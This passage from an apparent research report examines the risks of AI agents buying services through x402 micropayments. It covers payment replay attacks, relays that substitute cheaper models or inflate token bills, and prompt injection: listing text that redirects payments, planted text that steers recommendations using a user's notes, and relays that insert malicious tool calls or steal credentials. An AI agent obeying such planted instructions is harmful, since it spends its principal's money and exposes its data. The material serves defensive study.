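An agent can also pay for advice about whom to trust. One seller on Agentic.Market charges $0.20 to assess a payment before an agent makes it. The service considers the payee's reputation and the planned purchase, then recommends allowing the payment, allowing it with limits, refusing it or referring it to a person. The only contact in the listing is a page on the service's own website. Coinbase's general listing rules don't test whether such recommendations are sound, so the agent has no better reason to trust the adviser than the payee. The advice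 is also expensive for this trade. Checking all 208 purchases in the product video example would cost $41.60, more than twice what is in the firm's wallet, so the agent could afford only one check per seller.

### Open entry or gatekeeping

A review before listing would probably have stopped many of the ClawHub skills, since a single account was publishing them by the hundred. But reviewers can't do much about a product that changes later. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security got a malicious skill past a community repository's reviewers and every scanner they tried. The skill's files contained nothing harmful, but they directed agents to a web page, and the researchers added harmful instructions to that page after the skill had passed. The skill gave the researchers control of more than 26,000 agents.

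Pay-per-call services are always open to this kind of substitution, because a reviewer can buy a few results but can't inspect the program on the seller's server, and the seller can replace it afterwards. A bad service is still easier to remove than a bad skill, because it leaves no program on users' machines. Another malicious skill spread throughout July 2026. The sites hosting it took it down in early August, within twelve hours of a warning, but by then it had more than 1.7 million installations, and copies stayed on users' machines. Even after a bad service is removed, however, an agent that has saved its address can still go back and pay.

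The best argument for open entry is that careful review costs more than most sellers earn. By June 2026, more than two-thirds of the payees in Coinbase's catalogue had never earned $10. No catalogue could afford even an hour of review for each of them, so strict vetting would exclude most of them, including any honest newcomers with an unusual product. Strict vetting would also give the reviewer a lot of power. Coinbase already considers "ecosystem fit" when it chooses services to feature, and only services that take payments through its own facilitator can enter its catalogue.

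OpenAI's store for ChatGPT plugins, which reviewed every submission, closed in April 2024 after low adoption by developers and users. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* attributes the store's failure to the plugins' technical demands and limited abilities rather than to the review process.

The argument for vetting listings is that a bad one harms buyers who had no way to recognize it, while its owner risks almost nothing. How much this matters depends on the purchase. If a half-cent page comes back wrong, the firm loses half a cent and can try another scraper, but it can't get back unreleased product photographs that its agent sent to a dishonest image service. A catalogue can therefore stay open to any provider while each firm sets stricter rules for its own agent. The agent could buy public web pages from anyone but use only vetted providers for confidential material or for anything it installs.

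### Records, deposits and paid reviews

Tang and colleagues recommend that marketplaces publish records of what each tool returns next to its description. This would let buyers verify sellers' claims, and it needn't cost much: the 600 test runs in their study cost $8.94, or about 1.5 cents each. A marketplace could also spot exaggeration early by comparing each description with an example of the tool's output. In all four markets that collapsed, it took at most three rewrites for the number of unsupported claims to exceed the highest number in any other market, and buyers' success had not fallen before then.

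Apify is well placed to do this because it can observe the tools on its platform as they run. Coinbase's facilitator handles the payment but not the result, so Coinbase would have to pay for test calls like any other customer. It would need to use wallets that sellers don't recognize, because a dishonest seller could give a known tester better results. The marketplace should also choose the test inputs, because sellers would pick easy ones. Run records suit data services best, since they can show that a scraper returned a price but not that a generated video was worth $1.50.

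Requiring a deposit from sellers makes bad behavior expensive. If ClawHub had required $10 per skill, the twelve accounts would have had to put up $11,840. But most sellers in Coinbase's catalogue would not have earned back even a $10 deposit. Somebody must also decide when a seller should lose its deposit, and a dispute over a one-cent purchase costs far more than the purchase. Deposits make more sense for expensive services, or as protection against serious misconduct such as stealing data. Xiong and colleagues suggest requiring deposits from reviewers as well. A reviewer would put up more for a more influential review and lose the deposit if someone successfully disputed it.

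They also propose that each rating refer to a real payment or task. This would exclude the great majority of current ratings, but a seller could still buy from itself and get the money back. On Base, a fake review backed by a real payment would cost only the rating fee of about 0.27 cents plus Coinbase's charge of up to 0.1 cents. The rule would do more to prevent attacks on rivals. Someone who wanted to leave 50 bad reviews for a seller of $1.60 video clips would have to buy 50 clips and pay that seller $80.

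To counter self-purchases, Xiong and colleagues propose limiting the combined influence of reviewers whose wallets share a source of funds. They also propose replacing the average rating with a median or trimmed mean, so that one extreme rating can't decide the result. These measures make a false reputation harder to build but don't rule it out, because an attacker can hide the connection between wallets by funding them through separate routes.

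For cheap data, the firm may learn more from a trial purchase than from any rating. Its agent could buy five pages from each of three scrapers for 7.5 cents, compare them with the live sites, and give the rest of the order to the scraper that got the details right.

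## Whether the agent gets what it paid for

A scraper that returned five good pages in a trial can still take payment for the next page and send nothing or a copy that is a year out of date. x402 gives the buyer little protection against this because the facilitator checks the payment but never receives the page.

### Fair exchange

In a fair exchange, the provider gets paid if and only if the buyer receives the agreed service. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) cites a 1998 definition, under which either each side ends up with the item it expects or neither side learns anything more about the other's item. It also cites a 1999 proof that two parties can't achieve this without a third party. Roughly, one side has to hand over the last piece, and by then that side may already have everything it wanted. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two anonymous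 people who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same moment. A third party they both trust collects the two identity cards and then forwards them.

x402's facilitator doesn't play this role. It holds neither the money nor the result, and it submits the payment when the seller asks it to.

*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness for protocols that handle paid services. A purchase may succeed, so that the buyer gets the result and the seller gets the money, or abort, so that the buyer keeps the money and gets no result. The protocol is fair if a dishonest party has only a negligible probability of causing either of the other two outcomes, in which the buyer gets the result without paying or the seller is paid without delivering it. Researchers have produced both of these unfair outcomes with x402.

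### How x402 fails each side

Both failures are possible because the facilitator checks a payment before it settles. The check doesn't reserve the money or mark the authorization as used, so until the blockchain records the transfer, someone else can submit the same authorization, and other requests can include copies of it.

A buyer can therefore pay and still be refused. In *Five Attacks on x402*, Li and colleagues copied a payment authorization on its way to a live seller on a test network and submitted it to the token's contract themselves. The contract moved 0.0001 USDC of test money and marked the authorization's one-time number as used. When the seller's side then tried to settle, the contract rejected the payment as a repeat, and the seller sent the buyer another 402 reply.

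The money still went to the seller, because the signature fixes the payee. The attacker gains nothing directly and pays a transaction fee of about a cent, so this is sabotage rather than theft. The attacker must also intercept the authorization on its way to the seller. The larger danger may be that a simple agent signs again, because the second 402 reply looks like an ordinary request for payment. Before signing, its wallet software should check whether the token's contract has already recorded the original number.

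Restricting who may submit a payment would stop this attack. Ling and colleagues note that the token standard recommends a stricter kind of transfer for delegated payments, while x402's "exact" scheme requires the kind that anyone can submit. Such a restriction would not stop a seller from collecting payment normally and then withholding the result, which takes no technical skill.

In the opposite failure, one payment buys many deliveries. The *Five Attacks* researchers simultaneously sent 1,000 copies of a single $0.001 payment to another live seller on a test network. In the most successful round, the seller answered 248 requests, worth 24.8 cents, but collected only one payment. Each copy could pass the payment check because none had settled yet, and the blockchain's ban on reuse took effect only after the seller had answered.

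Ling and colleagues tried a smaller version with real money, using Coinbase's facilitator and a shop they had set up. They ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests. 6% of the rounds produced a second delivery, and none produced a third. The damage depends a good deal on the seller's software. Duplicate deliveries can also happen by accident, since agents and web servers routinely resend requests that seem to have failed.

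A seller can prevent replay by recording each payment's identifier before delivering anything and refusing any request that repeats one. *Five Attacks* added this check to its test server and found that it eliminated duplicate deliveries. None of the three software kits it audited included the check, although one had a mode that prevented duplicates by settling the payment before responding to the request.

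Sellers can also lose money through ordinary settings. Ling and colleagues tested a service that delivers before collecting payment by sending 50 requests in a second to a system that could settle only ten payments a second. The seller answered all 50 requests but collected only five payments. A buyer that disconnected after 500 tokens of an answer avoided paying in every trial. Web caches, which keep copies of recent pages to save time, can also let buyers avoid paying. When Li and colleagues placed a common caching server in front of a paid page without an instruction not to store it, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the page.

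A seller can avoid most of these losses by settling first, but the buyer then carries the risk. Settling first also takes time, because blockchains occasionally discard their newest blocks and a cautious seller waits until several more blocks have followed the payment. *Five Attacks* recommends waiting for at least three blocks for purchases under $1 and twelve for those above $10. In the researchers' tests, with a new block every two seconds, the typical waits were 6 and 25 seconds. When they assumed a 5% chance that the blockchain would drop a payment, sellers that didn't wait went unpaid for up to 5.2% of deliveries. They saw no dropped payments on the public test network, so the 5.2% figure depends on that assumption and is little evidence of how often sellers actually lose money this way.

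These tests count any successful reply as a delivery, even if it is a blank page or comes from a cheaper model than the one advertised.

### Whether a relay supplies the model it names

Relays are a good place to test for poor quality because a buyer can send the same questions to the original company. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays this way in October 2026. Each sold OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more.

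The researchers chose 25 questions for each model that the official version usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times at the relay and five times at the official service, and flagged the relay if the two success rates differed by more than their statistical rules allowed. They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. The worst result came from a cheap relay whose "Opus 5" answered 41% correctly, compared with 100% for the official model. The mildest flag was for a relay that scored 94% on the Astra questions, compared with 99% for the official service.

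The link with price is suggestive but weak. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. The researchers also didn't choose the relays at random, and they enlarged the sample after a pilot study of cheap relays.

A relay can be flagged even if it didn't swap the model, because instructions it adds to the request can also lower the score. In an early pilot, the official Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when the prompt told it to refuse questions it couldn't answer, and 20 of 40 once the researchers removed that instruction. One flagged relay appeared to add instructions for a coding assistant to every request, which might explain its result.

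A clean result also doesn't prove that the model is genuine. The researchers simulated relays that secretly mixed in answers from a cheaper model. When a quarter of the answers came from Claude Haiku 4.5 or GLM-4.5-Flash, the test caught every simulated relay. When a quarter of the supposed Astra answers came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, it caught only 4%. When half came from Luna, it caught 78%.

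Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven had gained or lost a flag. One relay that charged the official price had matched the official Astra in the first round but fell 25 percentage points behind in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not yet been awarded. This would fit a relay that sends some of its traffic to an older model. An agent that tests a relay only once, before a long job, could miss such a change.

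For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. On one question, the official count was 36 tokens and three relays reported about 4,400. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra tokens were hidden instructions that the relays actually sent or an accounting trick. They could match reported usage with account balances at only one of the five, and that relay did charge for the extra tokens. At its listed prices, the input for the 36-token question cost about 0.09 cents, around 17 times what 36 tokens would have cost. A buyer that pays a fixed price per call wouldn't notice the difference, but under "upto" the extra tokens could push the charge toward the ceiling.

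The study included only relays that accept a credit card or PayPal, not those that require cryptocurrency. It therefore left out sellers that take only x402 payments, which may be better or worse than those sampled.

### The price of work the buyer can't see

A seller that charges only for the visible answer can't set one price that suits both easy and demanding questions, because the hidden "thinking" text goes unbilled. The earlier 3-cent example illustrated this, and *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling and colleagues) gives a short general proof.

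Take one particular visible answer. Let *L* be the lowest cost of producing it, *H* the highest cost and *P* the price. An honest buyer with an easy question pays *P*/*L* times the cost. A buyer who provokes as much thinking as possible leaves the seller with a cost of *H*/*P* times the price. Multiplying the two ratios makes the price cancel out:

(*P*/*L*) × (*H*/*P*) = *H*/*L*.

The seller can therefore reduce one ratio only by raising the other. Suppose that hidden and visible tokens cost the same, that the cheapest run has no hidden tokens, and that the most expensive has Θ hidden tokens for every visible one. Then *H*/*L* = 1 + Θ. If both ratios were below √(1 + Θ), their product would be below 1 + Θ, which is impossible. So at least one of them must be at least √(1 + Θ).

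With Θ = 99, an answer of 100 visible tokens may need as many as 9,900 hidden ones. If the visible part alone costs the seller 0.1 cents, the most demanding run costs 10 cents:

| Price | Honest buyer pays | Seller's cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | The exact cost | 100 times the price |
| 0.5 cents | 5 times the cost | 20 times the price |
| 1 cent | 10 times the cost | 10 times the price |
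| 10 cents | 100 times the cost | The exact price |

At 1 cent, both ratios equal √100, or 10, and no other price makes the larger of the two any smaller.

Ling and colleagues estimate much lower values of Θ for ten commercial models, from 1.2 to 14.3, which give factors of about 1.5 to 3.9. These values are rough because the thinking text is hidden and they had to be taken from published research. A seller can limit how much the model thinks, but a limit of 900 hidden tokens still allows a ratio of 90 when the visible answer is ten tokens long. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and a seller whose customers mostly ask easy questions can charge the average cost and make a profit.

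Up to 2,835 services in Coinbase's catalogue appeared to sell work whose cost varies, and nearly all of them charged a fixed price, typically one cent. A fixed price also gives the seller a reason to do less work. The firm's agent pays $0.50 for a market research report because a more thorough report costs more to produce. A dishonest seller could cut the analysis short, keep the money it saved and return a report that looks much the same.

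If a seller charges for hidden tokens, an audit could check the seller's token count. CoIn, a method that Ling and colleagues describe, detected inflated counts 94.7% of the time. It needs the seller's cooperation, and even an accurate count wouldn't show that the reasoning in those tokens was useful.

### What the agent can check in the product video

Agents can test very little before they pay. In *The APIs That Charge Per Call And The APIs That Let You*, Lane (2026) searched a catalogue of 26,568 providers and found 71 that published a "dry-run" mode, which lets a customer see what a call would do without performing it, and 49 that documented payment by the call in a form programs can read. No provider offered both. Lane treats the counts as minimums, since some providers may have features they don't document.

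An agent can at least find out whether a service is running. x402station's *State of x402* (2026) reports the results of automatic tests run on every listed address every ten minutes. In one snapshot, 63.7% of addresses responded correctly, which for most services means only that they returned a request for payment.

Once the results arrive, the agent can check more, but how much depends on the purchase:

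| Purchase | What the agent can check | What the result doesn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 scraped pages, $1.00 | Whether each page has the requested fields, and whether a sample matches the live sites | Errors in the pages it didn't sample |
| Research report, $0.50 | Whether the sources exist and support the figures | How much searching and thinking the seller did |
| Six video clips, $9.00 | Length, resolution and whether the picture fits the prompt | Which model made the clips |
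| One hour of GPU time, $2.50 | The speed of a short test job | Whether the machine will stay that fast for the hour |

The firm may not care about everything in the last column. If a clip looks good enough for the video, the model that made it matters mainly because the firm paid for a better one. The hidden part matters more for the report, because a shallow search can miss a competitor and the firm couldn't tell from the text.

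### Spot checks and second purchases

A spot check catches widespread faults much more reliably than rare ones. If 20 of the 200 pages are wrong and the agent checks 20 at random, it has about an 89% chance of finding at least one bad page. If only two are wrong, the chance is 19%. To check them, the agent can open the live pages itself or buy the same 20 from a second scraper for 10 cents, at half a cent each.

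The firm could afford the extra dollar to buy every page twice, but if the two copies differ, the agent still doesn't know which is right, and if they agree, both sellers may have used the same supplier. Two payees are behind most of the entries in Coinbase's catalogue, so an agent that picks a second listing at random could easily end up with the same operator. Buying the clips twice wouldn't help either, because two video models produce different pictures from the same prompt even when both sellers are honest.

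Testing a relay takes more effort. At one cheap relay, the second round of Wu and colleagues' tests took 373 calls and cost $1.20, which covered two models and a separate content check. Asking the official service the same questions cost extra. Such a test would be excessive for a single $0.50 report, but reasonable for a firm that plans to send a relay thousands of requests. The firm would need to repeat the test periodically and mix the questions with ordinary work so that the relay can't detect them.

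### Signed responses and attested hardware

A seller can attach a digital signature to its response, which lets the buyer prove later exactly what the seller sent. A reseller's signature on a video clip shows only that the clip came from the reseller. But if the company that runs the video model signs the clip, and the signature names the model, the reseller can't pass off a cheaper model's work as that company's. Wu and colleagues point out that a signed answer doesn't verify the bill, and that even a signed token count may be wrong. The relays in their study offered no such proof through their ordinary interfaces.

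A relay could use attested hardware to show customers that it passes their requests on unchanged. Some processors have a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter, and they can issue a certificate that identifies the program running inside. The relay would run its forwarding software in that area.

A402, the protocol for which Li, Wang and colleagues defined fair exchange, uses such hardware to tie payment to delivery:

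1. Software acting for the buyer sets aside the price from a deposit and sends the request.
2. The provider's program runs the request in the protected area and encrypts the result with a new secret key. It returns the encrypted result with an incomplete signature that only the same key can complete.
3. The buyer's software checks the incomplete signature and signs a conditional payment.
4. The provider reveals the key to collect the money, and the buyer's software uses it to decrypt the result.

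If the provider never answers the request, the buyer can use the reserved money again after a time limit. If the provider tries to collect through the blockchain without sending the key, the completed signature becomes public, and the buyer's software can use it to calculate the key and get the result.

The prototype answered calls in about 350 milliseconds, with no blockchain wait added to each call. Opening and closing a deposit still normally requires blockchain transactions, so the method is better suited to buying 200 pages from one scraper than to buying a single report.

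A402 uses protected hardware as the third party that the proof says a fair exchange needs, so both sides have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The design also assumes that nobody can extract secrets by measuring the processor's timing or power use, although such attacks are a known risk. "Correct execution" means only that the approved program ran. If that program scrapes a page badly, the buyer still pays for the result. If it forwards a prompt to an outside video company, the certificate doesn't cover what happens there.

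### Escrow and refunds

In an escrow, a third party or a program on the blockchain holds the buyer's money until the seller has done the work. Xiong and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, an escrow that already accepts x402 payments. The agent pays into a shared contract, the provider does the job, and an evaluator assesses the work. The contract then pays the provider, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator.

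Escrow can also handle bills that depend on usage. *TrustedARI* (2026) proposes a system in which the agent deposits the most it expects to spend, and neither side can withdraw the money alone. After the call, the agent produces a cryptographic proof that the billed usage matches the figure in the seller's encrypted response, without revealing the rest of the response. This prevents anyone from changing the figure afterwards, but it wouldn't catch a seller that initially reported more tokens than were used.

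For very small purchases, the third party may cost more than the protection is worth. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory and Applications* (2022) notes that the established fair-exchange protocols it surveys ignore this cost. The set of defenses Ling and colleagues tested added about $0.002 to each settlement. If an escrow added the same amount, it would raise the price of a half-cent page by 40% and a $1.50 clip by about 0.1%. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a cheaper arrangement, in which the third party steps in only if one side cheats or its system crashes. They designed it for digital signatures, which a computer can check with certainty.

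Video clips and research reports are harder to judge. A program can refund the buyer automatically if nothing arrives before a deadline, but somebody has to decide whether a blurry clip deserves a refund. One minute of review by a person earning $30 an hour costs 50 cents, as much as the research report itself. An AI evaluator would be cheaper, but it would have the same clip as the buyer's agent and no more information about how the seller made it. If the evaluator earns its fee only when the seller gets paid, it also has an incentive to approve bad work.

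Without an escrow, a refund depends on the seller's goodwill, but the firm can still limit its losses. If its agent orders the six clips one at a time and checks each before buying the next, a seller that takes the money and sends nothing gets $1.50 instead of $9. At about 40 seconds per clip, this adds a little over three minutes to the job.

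## Hostile responses and data exposed to providers

A provider that sends a malicious response can harm the firm far more than one that sends nothing, because every purchase passes data in both directions. The provider's text enters the agent's context, which is the material its language model reads before choosing the next step. The provider also receives everything the agent included in its request.

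An agent may read text from a provider in the listing, the 402 reply, an error message and the result itself. The model receives this text in the same stream as its principal's instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. This allows prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an agent will read so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

### Bad products and hostile ones

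A bad product, like a scraper that returns last year's prices, fails to do what the buyer paid for, while a hostile one uses the agent's access to do something the buyer never asked for. A hostile product may otherwise work very well. For example, a scraper could deliver all 200 pages accurately but add one line of instructions for the agent to the last one, and a spot check of prices and ratings would find nothing wrong.

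*MalTool* (2026) classifies the harm from malicious tools by whether they leak data, alter it or stop something from working. It also notes that such a tool doesn't need to break in, because the agent chooses to run it for the task. The paper covers tools that users install, whereas a pay-per-call service can do harm only through the responses it sends back and the data it keeps. Even a page that costs half a cent can do serious damage if the agent reading it can run commands on a machine that holds the firm's files.

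### Planted text in a listing

Louck's 1,440 trials tested whether a marketplace description could redirect a payment. The description offered a payment service and told agents to send the money to the attacker's address. Each of eight models received three versions, which presented the instruction as a compliance rule, a technical override or an order from an authority. Each version ran 20 times at each of three settings for output randomness, for 180 trials per model. An attack counted as successful only if the agent chose the attacker's address for the payment, so a refusal that quoted the address didn't count.

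| Model | Released | Chose the attacker's address |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 2025 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0% |

Half of these models date from 2024 and only one from 2026, so the table is a poor guide to the models agents use now. Age doesn't explain the differences between them. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest of the eight, never chose the attacker's address, while Mistral Large, from December 2025, nearly always did. Louck credits the way developers trained the resistant models. That is plausible, but the experiment compared finished models from different companies and didn't vary any one model's training.

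An ordinary x402 purchase is somewhat harder to redirect. The wallet software takes the payee's address from the seller's 402 reply, so an address written into a listing has no effect by itself. The attack would work only if the planted text sent the agent to another website that demands payment, or if the agent's wallet could transfer money freely.

### Flaws that a better model can't fix

Louck calls an attack "semantic" if its chance of success depends on the model, and "structural" if an attacker can create conditions in which it is certain to work whichever model the platform runs. The study lists 33 structural flaws in three systems: CoralOS, Fetch.ai's uAgents (a toolkit for building agents that exchange messages) and the sample code for AP2.

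When CoralOS hires an agent that runs on someone else's server, it requests a wallet address from that server and passes the address to an escrow without checking whose it is. The language model takes no part in this step, so a more careful model would make no difference. When Louck ran the real code against a hostile server, the code accepted the attacker's address, though the test did not move money on a blockchain.

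The redirected payment in the 1,440 trials combines both kinds of flaw. CoralOS accepts whatever its marketplace server returns, so the planted text reaches every agent, and whether an agent obeys it depends on the model. Louck demonstrated the delivery with a fake marketplace server, but a real attacker would have to take over the genuine one or divert traffic from it. In an open catalogue an attacker needs to do neither, because sellers write their own descriptions, though the operator may screen them, as Coinbase does.

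The total of 33 includes one attack that chains three of the others. Most of the AP2 findings come from reading the sample code, and three of those fourteen flaws occur only in its Python version. A programmer can fix structural flaws permanently.

### Planted text that steers a choice

A provider can also profit without diverting a payment, by planting text that gets the agent to favor its product. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested this on assistants that make suggestions using a person's notes and history. The provider in the experiment controlled only the text attached to its own product and knew nothing about the user. In that text, it told the assistant to keep the product in focus, connect the product with what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help setting it up.

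The researchers wrote 144 test cases, each with a user profile and three competing products. In a third of the cases the provider's product was worse than its rivals on public measures of quality and cost, but it always met the user's core requirements. GPT-5 played the assistant and six different models played the user. The researchers repeated the tests in three existing environments that differ in how the assistant gets the user's information. They also compared the planted text with a neutral version. The table gives averages over the six simulated users.

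| Environment | Recommended, neutral text | Recommended, planted text | User accepted, neutral text | User accepted, planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 47.5% | 95.6% | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Acceptance rose by about 77, 47 and 34 percentage points. Most of the persuasion came from relating the product to the user's needs. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, acceptance was 12% with neutral text, 44% with only an instruction for the assistant to favor the product, and 80% with an added instruction to relate it to the user's needs. When the offer of help replaced that second instruction, acceptance was 34%. The provider never saw the user's notes, but the assistant read them and used them to make the provider's sales pitch.

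These percentages describe simulated users choosing among invented products, and Wang and colleagues don't offer them as estimates for real people. They also didn't test defenses. The recommendation columns are the closer comparison for a buyer agent that pays without asking anyone, because the agent buys whatever it chooses. Simulated users rejected many of the steered recommendations, especially in TGL, but no user reviews an autonomous purchase before it goes through.

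### Injection rates in newer models

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

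Later models have done better. According to Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 0.41% of coding tests on Claude Fable 5, released in June, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best score yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes few failures when the attack came directly through the chat and more when it came through tools and outside content, as an attack in a paid service's response would.

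Low success rates can still add up over a long order. Suppose an agent obeys one hostile page in 250, and a dishonest scraper plants instructions in all 200 pages the firm buys. If every page had an independent chance, at least one would succeed about 55% of the time. In practice, repeated attempts aren't independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, almost every attack would have succeeded within 30 tries, yet more than a fifth were still failing after 200. The 55% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit, but a single-attempt rate still understates the risk from a seller who supplies many responses.

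### Relays that rewrite an agent's actions

When an agent reaches its own model through a relay, the relay receives each answer before the agent does and can change it. Many answers contain tool calls, which are structured instructions that the agent's software carries out, such as running a command or installing a program. The software can't distinguish an altered tool call from a genuine one, so this is a structural flaw in Louck's sense. The injection rates in system cards don't measure this risk, because the relay can do damage without persuading any model.

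Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 relays, which they call routers, for this behavior. They bought access to 28 from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes the method. The researchers sent a coding agent's requests through each relay, ran every returned tool call in an isolated test environment, and watched for suspicious connections and file changes. They also gave the relays access to planted credentials that no honest party would use.

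| Behavior | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted key to an Amazon cloud account | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Other papers report 18 relays that abused credentials, a figure that appears to combine the last two rows. More relays could have copied credentials, because a planted key reveals a theft only when the thief uses it.

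Two of the nine relays that inserted code concealed it well enough that a short trial purchase would have cleared them. One inserted no code during the first 50 requests. The other attacked only coding sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval and the project was in one of two programming languages.

Even a buyer that trusts its relay may not know who else handles the traffic. The researchers set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other operators soon began routing their customers' traffic through them. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, 440 coding sessions passed through the decoys and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without a person's approval.

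Agents do little to protect themselves from tampering. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 malicious samples. Without added safeguards, the agents defended themselves against none of them. The damage can also be hard to notice. In *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a relay altered bug fixes for Django, a widely used web framework, and 69% of the altered fixes passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test.

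### Why a later study found no injection

In October 2026 tests, Wu and colleagues found quality and billing problems at some relays. They also looked for malicious additions by asking 20 relays for code and setup instructions. They screened 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands, web addresses and encoded text, and found no confirmed injections.

This is consistent with the earlier result. If 9 in 428 relays insert code, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time. Even at the rate for paid relays, 1 in 28, the chance of finding none would be 48%. The samples also came from different markets. Most of the 428 relays came from Chinese-language shops and communities, while the 20 had English websites and accepted credit cards or PayPal.

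The requests differed too, since Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless questions with no credentials or long history. They also didn't carry out any returned commands. A relay that attacks only unattended coding sessions would not have attacked these requests, and one that quietly copies keys would have returned normal answers. The study suggests that injection isn't routine at relays of this type, but it can't show that any particular relay is safe.

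In the tests, four relays also returned a total of 30 tool calls even though the requests had forbidden them, and 24 of these came from one relay. The calls were for a dummy tool, and none appeared in the second round. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the relays or the models behind them were responsible. Either way, an agent's own software has to enforce a ban on tool calls, because stating it in the request may not be enough.

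### What leaves with a request

Encryption protects a request from outsiders on the way to the provider, which then reads it in full. In the product video example, the firm's agent could give away:

- Its plans, through prompts. The question it sends for the $0.50 research report probably names the product and the market.
- Files, such as photographs of a product that isn't on sale yet.
- Personal data, if the agent includes customer names or reviews in a request.
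- Credentials, including passwords and keys that happen to be in a file or an error message the agent passes along.
- The pattern of its purchases. The 200 web addresses it sends to the scraper show which competitors the firm is watching.

A relay between the agent and its main model has access to more data than any of these sellers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a relay can read: prompts, tool descriptions, tool results and any credentials in the traffic. The tool results include what the agent bought elsewhere, so the relay could also read the research report and the competitors' pages.

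Credentials can also leak through ordinary logs. CoralOS puts each agent's secret key in the URLs of the agent's requests and logs those URLs by default. Louck found a key in the server's logs 138 milliseconds after a session began and used it to take over the agent's session.

When an agent pays from a crypto wallet, the provider learns the wallet's address and can look up its other payments on the public blockchain. A subscription paid by card doesn't expose this history. A video seller that can tell from the prompt which firm it is dealing with could see when the firm paid other sellers and how much, and could guess what it bought from those whose addresses the seller recognized. Prepaid credit reveals less, because one payment on the blockchain covers many requests.

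### What each defense stops

No single measure covers both directions of the channel:

| Defense | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating responses | Planted text that triggers payments or commands | False content |
| A fixed payee list | Payments to unlisted addresses | Hostile text and data theft by listed sellers |
| Sending minimal data | Exposure of whatever the agent leaves out | Misuse of what the seller needs |
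| Single-use credentials | Later use of a stolen key | Misuse before the key expires |
| Signed responses | Changes made by a relay | Hostile text from the signer |

The firm can isolate responses by having a separate model, with no access to the wallet, the files or the command line, read each scraped page. That model enters the product's name, price and rating in a fixed form, and ordinary software checks the form before the main agent sees it. A hidden instruction could then corrupt a price but couldn't start a payment. This method works better for product pages than for the research report, whose value is in its free text.

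Isolation doesn't help when the main agent's model is behind a relay. A command filter offers some protection in that case. Liu and colleagues built one that blocks downloads from unlisted websites and installations of unlisted packages. According to Crosley, it stopped all 1,000 attack samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by hosting the malicious file on a permitted website.

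A payee list works only if the firm chooses the addresses. If the wallet software automatically adds addresses supplied by a marketplace, a hostile marketplace can put itself on the list. Louck lists weak enforcement of payee restrictions as one of the gaps in AP2's specification.

Sending less data is the only one of these measures that works against a seller who secretly keeps a copy. The agent can use a code name for the product, remove customer names and request some irrelevant pages from the scraper to disguise its interests. Using a new wallet for each project may not hide that the projects share a buyer, because a shared source of funds can still link the wallets.

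An "exact" x402 payment is already a single-use credential, and the firm can limit access to its files in a similar way. It could give the video seller a link that opens one photograph for ten minutes, instead of having the agent send the password to the firm's whole archive, though the seller can still keep a copy of the photograph.

Signed responses would let buyers detect when a relay has altered an answer, but the model company has to provide the signatures. In the design by Luo and colleagues, the company signs the parts of an answer that the agent will carry out, and a small program on the buyer's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. In tests, the program rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and it added less than 0.02% to the response time. Crosley notes that Liu and colleagues found no major model company offering such signatures. Signatures don't stop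 a relay from reading the traffic, so Luo and colleagues add optional encryption for the message body.

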